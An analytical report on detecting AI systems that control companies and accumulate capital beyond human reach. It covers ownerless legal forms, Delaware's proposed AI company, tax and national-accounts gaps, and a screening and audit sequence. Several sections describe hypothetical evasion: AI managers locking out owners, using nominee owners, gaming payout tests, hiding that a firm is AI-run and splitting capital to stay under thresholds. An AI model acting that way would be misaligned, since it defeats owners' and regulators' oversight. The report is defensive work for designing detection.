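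Property law may have to deal with assets left without an owner. Fagan (2026) points out in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that ownership has traditionally depended on tracing things to a person, and that the law can give abandoned property to a new owner. Some US states have been changing their business laws to accommodate companies that run on code (Reyes, 2021). Wyoming did so in 2021 for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose rules run as software on a blockchain and whose members usually vote with digital tokens.

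### Ownerless organisations that people run

Companies that belong to no human are neither new nor rare. An industrial foundation is a self-governing body, usually set up by a company's founder, that owns a business and has no shareholders. A purpose trust holds property for a stated aim instead of for named people. Some nonprofit corporations have no members, so the board chooses its own successors. LoPucki would call all of these autonomous but not algorithmic, because people make their decisions.

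| Organisation | What it holds | Where the profit goes |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation, Denmark | Assets of about €142 billion at the end of 2024, including 77% of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk | Reinvestment and grants, mainly for science |
| Robert Bosch Stiftung, Germany | About 94% of the shares in Bosch, which had sales of about €90 billion in 2024 | Mostly stays in the company; the foundation's part goes to charity |
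| Tata Trusts, India | 66% of the holding company of the Tata group | Charity |
| Patagonia Purpose Trust, United States | All the voting shares of a clothing company worth about $3 billion in 2022 | Environmental causes, after reinvestment |

These foundations resemble AI-controlled accumulation in saving data because their capital can grow for a century and no shareholder can claim it. But human trustees can approve grants at any time, and courts or public supervisors can usually remove trustees who misuse the money. Unless statisticians listed these foundations separately in the ownership accounts, any remainder without an assigned owner would include them.

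Foundations may also be an easier route to AI control than Bayern's method. A small memberless company would need many years of growth to affect national statistics. If the trustees of a large foundation came to approve whatever their AI adviser recommended, the system would immediately control billions through an established legal form. The trustees could take control back at any meeting, so the test of AI control is whether they ever reject a recommendation.

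### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

In July 2026 Delaware proposed the artificial intelligence company (AIC), a legal form for AI-run firms. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes the proposal. Both writers are promoting the idea. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework.

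An AI agent would manage the AIC's daily business, and the company could own property and go to court in its own name. Its single member, either a person or another entity, would have to keep it adequately funded. The member would owe its debts only if they failed to do so or used the company for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. The AIC would have to keep a log of its activities and tell everyone it deals with that it is part of a test. A committee would decide which firms could join, and officials could suspend a firm or ask a court to dissolve it. The scheme would exclude banking and end after 30 months.

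The activity log would be the most useful part for detecting AI-controlled accumulation, since it could show whether a member had asked for money and how the agent had responded. The single member is less useful than it sounds, because Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the member's duty to put money in but not a right to take it out. The member can also be an entity, so an AIC could belong to a memberless company from another state unless the admissions committee checked who owned the member.

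No such law has come into force. A corporate law blog reported in July that legislators would probably introduce the bill in 2027. On the same blog, Jenkins (2026) asks in *Alternative Entities* why anyone would want to protect the owners of such a company from liability. In November, Quinn (2026) still described the bill as a proposed law in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, and raised a question about its transparency.

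### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, proposes an AI-run "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that could not lose its human owners so easily. Founders would have to disclose the owners when they set up the firm, and a sale of the firm would take effect only once the parties had recorded it publicly, as with house sales in many places. This would block Bayern's method, because a founder couldn't withdraw without naming a human successor, but a recorded owner could still be a nominee.

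The firm's digital certificates depend on a system of keys. The human owner gives a master key to an AI manager, which can then spend the firm's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits. The manager issues weaker keys to other AI systems, such as one that can make purchases of up to $100. An investigator could therefore trace a payment to the key that authorised it, not just to the firm.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect AI managers to look after the firm's resources because the managers need money and computing power for their own goals. Firms that let in AI systems with conflicting goals would waste their assets and fail. Each surviving firm would pursue consistent goals, generally those of its top AI managers. That would help courts, because a fine would deter the systems responsible. But the firm would also be saving for the AI manager's purposes while the register lists a human as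 its owner. If the owner can cancel the master key and withdraw the money, the firm is merely AI-run. If the AI manager can lock the owner out, the firm's saving is AI-controlled accumulation, even if its records are excellent.

### Manfred and the responsible-party rule

On May 1, 2026, an AI agent called Manfred formed its own American company, according to its developer, Justice Conder of ClawBank. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) repeats the claim that Manfred filled in a form on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) website, received a tax number within seconds, opened an insured bank account and set up a crypto wallet, and that no human signed the founding documents. Claw Times (2026) calls the company the agent's own property, but says the law allows this only if a human co-signs the initial filing. This conflicts with the most important claim, that no human signed.

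The tax form makes the stronger claim doubtful. An applicant must name a responsible party, a natural person with a taxpayer number who has ultimate effective control over the company. As BlockEden.xyz points out, either the form named a human, in which case Manfred doesn't officially control the company, or it was inaccurate. The bank account poses the same problem, because the bank must check the identity documents of the people behind it, and Manfred has none.

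Most likely, Manfred filled in the forms and a human's name was on them. That would make the company AI-run but human-owned. It is probably also tiny, since Manfred's developer was still planning to start automated trading in May, and small AI businesses with a human in charge already earn more than any earnings Manfred has reported.

The responsible-party rule ensures that a human is present when a company gets its tax number, but not afterwards. A founder following Bayern's steps could obtain the number and then withdraw. Companies must tell the IRS within 60 days if their responsible party changes, but a memberless company would have nobody to name. If it reported nothing, the founder would still be wrongly listed. The IRS could look for companies whose responsible party had died or denied any involvement, though it would mostly find small businesses that had forgotten to update a form.

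### Where an ownerless company appears in the accounts

National accounts divide the economy into institutional units, which can own assets, take on debts and do business with others in their own right. A memberless LLC qualifies if the law recognises it. Statisticians would count the program that runs it as one of the company's assets rather than as a separate unit.

Each unit has a country of residence, normally the place where it has its main economic interests. If a company has no staff or premises, statisticians use the country whose law created it. Such an LLC formed in Delaware is therefore resident in the United States, even if it rents computing in Iceland and sells to customers in Japan. It belongs to the nonfinancial corporate sector if it mostly sells goods or nonfinancial services, and to the financial sector if it mostly trades or manages financial assets. A nonprofit that gives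 its services away belongs to the sector for nonprofits that serve households.

US statistics complicate this because BEA classifies a business as a corporation based on whether it must file a corporate tax return. Most LLCs don't file one, and their members report the profit on their own returns.

| AI-run LLC | Where its retained profit appears in US accounts |
|---|---|
| It chooses to pay tax as a corporation | Corporate saving |
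| Its only member is a corporation | The saving of the member |
| Its members are people | Household income |
| It has no members and files no return | Nowhere, except by chance in an estimate of unreported income |

If the LLC's only member is a person, the accounts count all its profit as that person's income, even if the AI systems never pay any of it out. A search for AI-controlled accumulation in corporate saving would therefore miss the company. The rule is circular for two LLCs that own each other, because each would pass its profit to the other. An ownerless company appears in corporate saving only if it elects to be taxed as a corporation. All its after-tax profit then counts as saving, because it has no owner to receive a dividend.

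An ownerless company would also have an unusually high net worth. In the national accounts, shares are a liability of the company that issued them, so a company with $100 million of assets and shares worth $100 million has a net worth of zero. An ownerless company with the same assets has no shares, so its net worth is $100 million. In principle, an analyst could look for growing corporate wealth that no shareholder holds. In practice, this wealth would be hard to detect because the market value of companies' shares differs from the replacement cost of their assets by trillions of dollars, for the same reasons that make Tobin's q hard to interpret.

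### Organisations with no registration

Many decentralised organisations never register anywhere. Their treatment depends on whether anyone stands behind the software.

A DAO whose human members vote on its spending resembles a partnership. If it keeps full accounts and acts like a separate business, it could count as a corporation, but statisticians would first have to decide which country it belongs to. If it does not qualify as a corporation, its assets belong to its members, and each country should count its own residents' share. In practice, a DAO with 10,000 anonymous token holders would be missing from most countries' figures. Courts have also had to decide how to classify DAOs. In 2023 a US regulator won a default judgment against Ooki DAO on the basis that it counted as a "person", although it was not registered.

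If a program holds the keys to a wallet and no person or company owns or controls the program, there is no institutional unit, because nothing in the arrangement can legally own assets. National accounts include an asset only if some unit owns it, so the wallet is on nobody's balance sheet. A cloud company that sells it $1 million of computing still records the sale, and statisticians would have to guess who the customer was. They might record the sale as an export, household spending or another firm's running costs. A wrong guess would move saving between sectors or add to the statistical discrepancy.

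### Two kinds of crypto asset

The United Nations' 2025 handbook classifies crypto assets by whether someone owes the holder anything.

| | With an issuer's liability | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A stablecoin that its issuer will exchange for a dollar | Bitcoin |
| Type of asset | Financial, like a deposit or a bond | Nonfinancial and not produced, like land |
| Saving if a firm earns 10 and buys it | 10 | 10 |
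| Net lending | 10 | 0 |

A firm that buys stablecoins has in effect lent money to the issuer. Bitcoin is nobody's debt, so the accounts treat buying it like buying the farmland in the earlier example. An AI-run firm could therefore change its net lending from 10 to zero by swapping stablecoins for bitcoin. Classification also depends on the details of each token. A token that entitles its holder to part of a project's fees looks more like a share, even if the project has no legal form.

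### A treasury that grows from $10 million to $50 million

Suppose a company without owners pays US corporate tax, and a program manages its treasury. In January it holds tokens with no issuer behind them that cost it $10 million. By December the price has risen fivefold, so they are worth $50 million. The accounts connect the two values like this:

value at the end = value at the start + purchases − sales + revaluation

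50 = 10 + 0 − 0 + 40

Like any capital gain, the $40 million leaves saving at zero, although the company is five times richer.

The company then sells half its tokens for $25 million and buys servers with the money. Leaving tax aside, its saving is still zero. Its net lending is also zero, because the token sale offsets the $25 million investment in servers. The company has acquired a $25 million computing business, but data on saving, debt and new shares, the three sources of growth examined so far, would not show where the money came from.

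The treasury may have other receipts, and only some of them count as income. The amounts in the table below are invented, and the table leaves out token sales.

| During the year | $ million | Effect on saving, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the price of its tokens | 40 | 0 |
| Fees from people who use its software | 3 | +3 |
| Interest on stablecoins it lends out | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Computing, legal and other running costs | −1.5 | −1.5 |
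| Sale of new tokens that give investors a vote | 5 | 0 |
| One-off gift of tokens from the founder | 2 | 0 |
| Tax at 21% on fees and interest, less costs | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| **Saving** | | **1.58** |

Selling voting tokens raises money, as issuing shares does. The gift is a capital transfer, so, like the tariff refunds, it raises net lending but not saving. If the program trades by quoting prices to buyers and sellers and earning the difference, it provides a service, and its margin counts as income. If it buys a token and later sells it at a higher price, the profit is a capital gain. An agent like Manfred, with a plan to trade crypto, could make most of its money from capital gains, which saving excludes.

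Tax can make the company look as if it is losing money. If it sells half its tokens for $25 million, having bought them for $5 million, it owes $4.2 million in tax on the $20 million gain. The accounts leave out the gain but deduct the tax, so saving falls from $1.58 million to −$2.62 million in a year when the company's net worth rises by about $39 million. A search for firms with high saving would rank it near the bottom.

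### How large such treasuries are

According to public trackers, DAOs held roughly $20 billion in their combined treasuries in 2025. Much of that was in tokens the DAOs had issued themselves, which are like a company's own unsold shares. Those tokens would have no value in the accounts, so the true total is considerably smaller. People still vote on most of the spending. At a 15% return, even the full $20 billion would earn $3 billion a year, about 1.4% of the 2025 discrepancy.

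Strategy, a conventional listed American company run by people, owned more than 640,000 bitcoins in late 2025, worth several times as much as all DAO treasuries combined. It paid for them largely by selling shares and borrowing, so its purchases appear in the accounts, but its gains don't.

On most public blockchains, anyone can see how much a crypto treasury's wallet holds and every payment it has made, without waiting two years for a tax return. An analyst could list large wallets that had grown for years without sending anything to an exchange where people turn tokens into cash. Some would belong to patient investors and others to people who had lost their passwords, and the blockchain doesn't record who or what holds the key to any of them.

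## Which indicators together could identify AI-controlled accumulation

To identify AI-controlled accumulation, an analyst has to show that AI systems run a firm, that the firm's capital is growing, that those systems decide how much profit it keeps, and that no human can in practice compel a payout. Tax records can show the growth and some registers list the owners, but governments collect almost no data on who makes firms' decisions. The closest official data come from surveys of how firms use AI.

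### What surveys of AI use measure

The main American source is the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In its AI supplement, businesses say whether they use AI in each of 15 functions, including strategy, finance and management. They also report whether AI has taken over employees' tasks or changed employment, and whether they bought computing power or cloud services for it. No question covers who approves the budget or who can order a payout.

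In the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0% of US employers used AI, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of Census Bureau survey results by the consultancy Kent Applied. The figure depends on the question's wording. Until November 2025, the bureau asked about AI use in "producing goods or services". When it changed this to "any of its business functions", the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). In October 2026, after an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether this would affect the results, but the rate hardly changed, from 24.6% before the change to 24.2% and then 25.0% after it.

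The choice of respondents matters even more. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, report that 18% of US employers used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. A survey of executives in the same months put the rate for US firms at 78%, according to the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. The St. Louis Fed attributes much of the higher rate in such surveys to how researchers weight the answers. Payment records show that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), but the records cover only customers of Ramp, a business payments company.

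Using AI is very different from being controlled by it. Of the AI users that Bonney and colleagues studied, 66% used it only to help people with their tasks, and of the firms that had replaced employees' tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. Some 45% of users applied AI to strategy and business development, which sounds closest to AI control, but a manager who asks a chatbot to criticise a business plan would give that answer too. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

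A few surveys cover AI's role in decisions. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. Even a fully autonomous use could be a filter that blocks suspicious card payments at a bank whose directors set every dividend. The Bank of England and the UK's financial regulator have been working on an update to the survey. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that 84% of businesses using AI had people contribute to or check its output at least some of the time. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of decision-makers in a survey that the software company SAS commissioned said AI agents had some decision-making role in their organisations. They also gave their reasons for overriding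 the AI, and they couldn't have overridden it if it controlled the firm.

Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) point out in *The Agentic Economy* that a firm can use AI tools without delegating important economic decisions to them. They add that comparable worldwide data on delegated tasks, audit logs and human override don't exist yet.

The Census Bureau also samples only businesses with employees, so it would miss an AI-run firm with no payroll. Answering is voluntary, and only about 10% of sampled businesses responded while the survey included the extra AI questions. An AI system that handles a firm's paperwork could fill in the survey form on the firm's behalf.

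### The indicators

The table lists the data that an analyst would need, who has them now, and which ordinary explanation each would help to rule out.

| Indicator | Who holds the data now | New question or filing | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll and computing as shares of cost | The tax agency for payroll; the firm and its cloud provider for computing | A line for computing, owned or rented, on business tax returns | Family firms with ordinary staff; shells with neither staff nor computers |
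| Who approves budgets and payouts | The firm and, in part, its bank | Who can reject an AI system's spending plan, and when they last did | AI-run firms that people still direct |
| Lifetime payouts against lifetime profit | The firm; the tax agency in part | Running totals since the firm's founding | Firms that only moved dividends from one year to another |
| A named human able to order a distribution | Registers in some countries; in the United States, mostly just the firm | The people who could order one, and the document that gives them the power | Private and offshore owners who are content to wait |
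| Payments among AI-run firms | Banks and card companies, each for its own customers | A marker for AI-run firms in business tax numbers | AI-run firms that sell mainly to people |
| A separate subsector for AI-run firms | Nobody | The same marker in statisticians' business registers | Booms and tax changes at human-run firms |

An analyst has to look at payroll and computing costs together. An AI-run firm would have a tiny payroll and a large computing bill, while a shell company that holds patents has almost no payroll or computing bill. A bitcoin-mining company with five employees would also have a tiny payroll and a large computing bill, so this indicator can only identify firms that AI might be running. Analysts should compare firms within one industry, because 39.7% of information businesses but only about 14% of retailers used AI in May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large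 Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). They should also count payments to contractors, since a firm can keep its payroll near zero by hiring people through other companies.

Signatures on budgets are weak evidence of human control. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, as *How to Count AIs* notes, so every Delaware corporation has people who can sign whatever its AI systems propose. A better indicator would be when a named person last rejected or changed a plan, and whether the firm then did as that person said. The firm's bank can help, because it knows who can authorise payments and who can withdraw that permission.

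The payout indicator is a simple ratio:

lifetime payout ratio = dividends and buybacks since founding ÷ after-tax profit since founding

A firm that has earned $400 million and paid out $20 million has a ratio of 5%. Many healthy companies have had ratios about this low, including the low-dividend manufacturers that Fazzari and colleagues studied. The ratio also isn't meaningful until a firm has made a profit overall, so it can't identify a young firm still growing on investors' money.

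The ownership filing should name the smallest group of people who could order a distribution. In a company with a single owner, that is the owner. At Meta it is Mark Zuckerberg, whose votes can replace the board. At most listed companies it is a majority of the directors, and at a foundation it is the trustees. In Bayern's company with 1,000 paid strangers, no such group exists, because 20 members have promised to block any change. American filings contain nothing like this. A Delaware LLC's founding certificate, for example, has to give only its registered office's address and its agent's name and address.

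### Payments that stay inside a group

Suppose a group of AI-run firms receives $200 million in a year, $150 million from other members of the group and $50 million from outside customers. The group pays $10 million to employees and contractors and $5 million in tax, and spends the other $35 million on servers from outside suppliers. Three-quarters of the group's receipts come from its own members, and its owners receive nothing.

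Banks could measure this ratio if they knew which customers were AI-run, though each bank would see only the transactions that pass through it. Countries that make companies list their business customers on value-added tax returns have more complete data. The analyst would need to combine companies with the same owner before calculating the ratio, because companies in an ordinary corporate group also buy a lot from one another. A high ratio isn't enough to show AI control, because AI companies already invest in one another and buy one another's products under human management.

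A separate subsector for AI-run firms would keep their saving from being hidden by the error in the total for all nonfinancial corporations. The national accounts handbook already divides these corporations according to whether a government, private residents or foreigners control them, and statisticians could add a line for AI-run firms. If such firms saved $5 billion a year and the error were 6.5% of saving, as it was for all nonfinancial corporations in 2025, the error in the new line would be about $0.3 billion, compared with $207.5 billion in the total. A group that starts by saving $1 billion a year and doubles that amount every year would be visible in its first year instead of its ninth.

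The subsector would include only firms that statisticians had identified as AI-run, so a firm that hid that it was AI-run would stay in the larger total. Statisticians should also divide the subsector by whether a human can order a distribution. Otherwise it would combine AI-controlled firms with AI-run firms whose owners collect quarterly dividends.

### Why a good screen mostly flags innocent firms

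Suppose a country has a million firms, and 100 of them are cases of AI-controlled accumulation. A screen that catches 90% of the true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other firms would correctly flag 90 firms and wrongly flag 9,999, so fewer than one flagged firm in 100 would be a true case. Flagging every firm that uses AI would be far worse, because at the Census Bureau's latest rate of AI use, it would flag about 250,000 firms.

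Independent tests improve the odds quickly. After n tests of the same accuracy,

odds of a true case = (100 ÷ 999,900) × (0.90 ÷ 0.01)ⁿ

Each test that a firm fails multiplies the odds that it is a true case by 90. This assumes that the test results are independent among true cases and also among other firms.

| Tests that a firm has to fail | True cases flagged | Other firms flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
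|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two, independent | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Three, independent | 73 | 1 | 99% |
| Two, where the second repeats 10% of the first one's false flags | 81 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Two, where the second repeats half of them | 81 | 5,000 | 2% |

Each extra test also loses some true cases. With three tests, 27 of the 100 would escape.

The last two rows are more realistic, because tests often share data or have a common cause of error. For example, a family might own a small data-centre company with two employees and leave its profit inside to postpone tax. The company would have a low lifetime payout ratio, high saving and a tiny payroll. If the family lives abroad, the company also has no reason to raise its dividend after a domestic tax cut. It would fail four tests, but all four results would reflect the same two facts, that the family doesn't need the money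 and that machines do the work. A mistake on a tax return would also affect every ratio calculated from it. A bank record of a payment to the owner is more useful than a fourth ratio because it comes from another source and can contradict the ratios.

If 100 AI-controlled firms all used the same model and copied the same legal arrangements, a trick that hid one of them from a test would probably hide the others from it too.

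An analyst could measure the false-alarm rate by running the screen on tax returns from 2015, when no AI system could run a company, so every flag would be false. That rate would probably understate today's, because more human-run firms now have small payrolls and large computing bills. Nobody can measure the catch rate from tax returns without a confirmed case, but researchers could set up a few small firms, instruct their AI managers to refuse payouts, and see whether the screen flags them.

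### An order of testing

The order of the tests makes no difference to which firms fail all of them, but it has a large effect on the cost. A sensible sequence starts with records that the government already has:

1. **Tax records.** The tax agency calculates payroll share, growth in assets and lifetime payouts for every business, including those without employees.
2. **Signed answers.** Flagged firms state who can order a distribution, who last rejected an AI system's plan, and whether any owner has asked for money and received it. A named human signs under penalty of perjury.
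3. **Ownership and payments.** The agency compares the answers with ownership and bank records. It sets aside subsidiaries whose parents can withdraw the cash, and foundations whose trustees make the decisions.
4. **Audit.** Examiners visit the remaining firms and find out who decides.

Suppose the tax records work as well as the hypothetical screen, and the signed answers and ownership records together serve as an independent second test. If checking a firm's answers costs $50 and an audit costs $20,000, checking 10,089 firms and auditing 181 would cost about $4.1 million, compared with $20 billion for auditing all one million firms.

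The Census Bureau could not choose which firms to audit, because the law lets it use survey answers only to produce statistics. It could ask a sample of firms the same questions and publish how many have nobody who can order a payout, but the agency doing the audits would have to start from its own records.

The screen would miss ten true cases among about 990,000 unflagged firms, so a random audit of 1,000 of those firms would have about a 1% chance of including a missed case. Auditing the largest firms regardless of their screening results makes more sense, because a single large company could hold more capital than thousands of small ones.

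In the audit, examiners could read budgets, minutes and the records of the firm's AI systems. They could also test the owner's power directly:

1. The examiner draws a date and an amount by lottery and tells only the owner.
2. The owner orders the payout through the firm's normal procedure.
3. The examiner records how long the money takes to reach the owner's account, and whether any AI system delayed it or changed the amount.
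4. The owner withdraws the AI systems' access to the firm's bank account for a day, and the examiner checks that they can't make payments.
5. A year later, the examiner checks whether the owner still has the money.

A refusal could be innocent. Lenders often limit dividends, and companies generally can't pay one that would leave them unable to pay their debts. The requested dividend has to stay within those limits, or the drill would raise another false alarm.

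### Nominee owners and token payouts

Once AI-run firms knew the tests, they could change what they report without changing who is in control. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites Wu (2025), who found that when regulators measure compliance with something specific, such as a crash-test dummy, companies without strong internal alignment mostly work to pass that test and neglect the policy's broader aim.

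If regulators cleared any firm with a lifetime payout ratio of at least 5%, a firm could pass and still grow quickly. A firm that earns 100% a year on its capital and keeps everything would reach 1,024 times its original size after ten years. If it paid out 5% of its profit, it would reach about 795 times, so passing the test would reduce its final size by less than a quarter. A 50% threshold would limit it to about 58 times its original size, but many ordinary growing companies would also fail. Regulators should therefore use the ratio only to choose which firms to examine, not to clear them.

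A payout on demand is harder to fake, because a firm that always pays whatever its owner orders, even if only to pass the test, is under its owner's control. The AI systems can keep control only if the owner never uses this power or secretly returns the money, which is why they would want a nominee owner.

The nominee is a weak point in the arrangement. If examiners privately told the retired teacher in the earlier example that the law would not enforce her promise, she could order a $5 million distribution and keep it. If she returned the money, her bank records would be evidence of the arrangement. Signing a false statement would also expose her to prosecution, and she has much more to lose than the software does. A loyal or frightened nominee could still conceal the arrangement for years.

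An owner who truly agrees with the AI systems' plans might never want a payout, but the drill would show that they could get one, so the firm would not count as AI-controlled.

### Cost and privacy

Most of the burden falls on innocent firms. In the example, 9,999 firms would have to answer questions because of a false flag, and about 100 would be audited. If the questions took 20 minutes, like the Census Bureau's survey, the flagged firms would spend about 3,400 hours in total answering them. A new line on every tax return could easily take more time. If it took each firm three minutes, a million firms would spend 50,000 hours on it.

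Governments could exempt small firms without losing much ability to detect AI-controlled accumulation. A firm that doubles its capital every year takes just over three years to grow from $1 million to $10 million, so an annual check with a $10 million threshold would still catch it early. The threshold would have to apply to the combined capital of related firms, or an AI system could stay below it by dividing its capital among 50 companies.

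Privacy is a stronger objection. The EU's highest court ruled against unrestricted public access to ownership registers, and the United States has decided to delete the ownership information that Americans supplied. A family might reasonably object to telling the government who can take money out of its company and when someone last did. But the test doesn't require a public register. The tax agency could keep the answers confidential, as it does with tax returns, and statisticians could publish only totals.

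A voluntary filing would protect privacy better but would defeat its purpose, because firms with something to hide would not file. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* that voluntary adoption of their A-corps would be insufficient for the same reason. A compulsory filing would face political resistance in the United States, so the first version would more likely come from a country such as Norway or France that already links companies to their owners.

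### Firms that lose control while still paying dividends

A screen for low payouts would miss a large company whose AI systems keep paying the usual dividend while taking over every other decision. Loss of control might well start in such companies.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same concern about armed forces, warning that people might not notice subtle losses of control until they have given up their authority. It suggests that long-running studies, or methods like those for forecasting time series, might detect these losses earlier.

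The obvious indicator to track within companies is how often people reject AI systems' proposals. Suppose a board rejected 12 of 100 proposals in one year, five in the next and none in the third. The directors may have stopped reading the proposals, or the proposals may have improved. To find out, an auditor could include some deliberately bad proposals, much as airports test security staff with fake images of weapons. If directors who read the proposals would catch each bad one half the time, they would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of approving ten in a row. The auditor would have to stop the firm from carrying out any bad proposals the board approved.

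Audits of the largest firms should include this test, whether or not the firms pay dividends. But the test measures whether directors are paying attention, and inattentive directors may still be able to take back control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI systems. By that standard, a board that approves everything has not lost control if it can still order a larger dividend and get it. Examiners could ask the directors to order, without consulting the AI systems, a larger dividend that they had already planned, and to replace the software that manages the firm's cash. They would need to repeat the exercise every few years, because by the next audit the company may have nobody left who knows how to manage without its AI systems.
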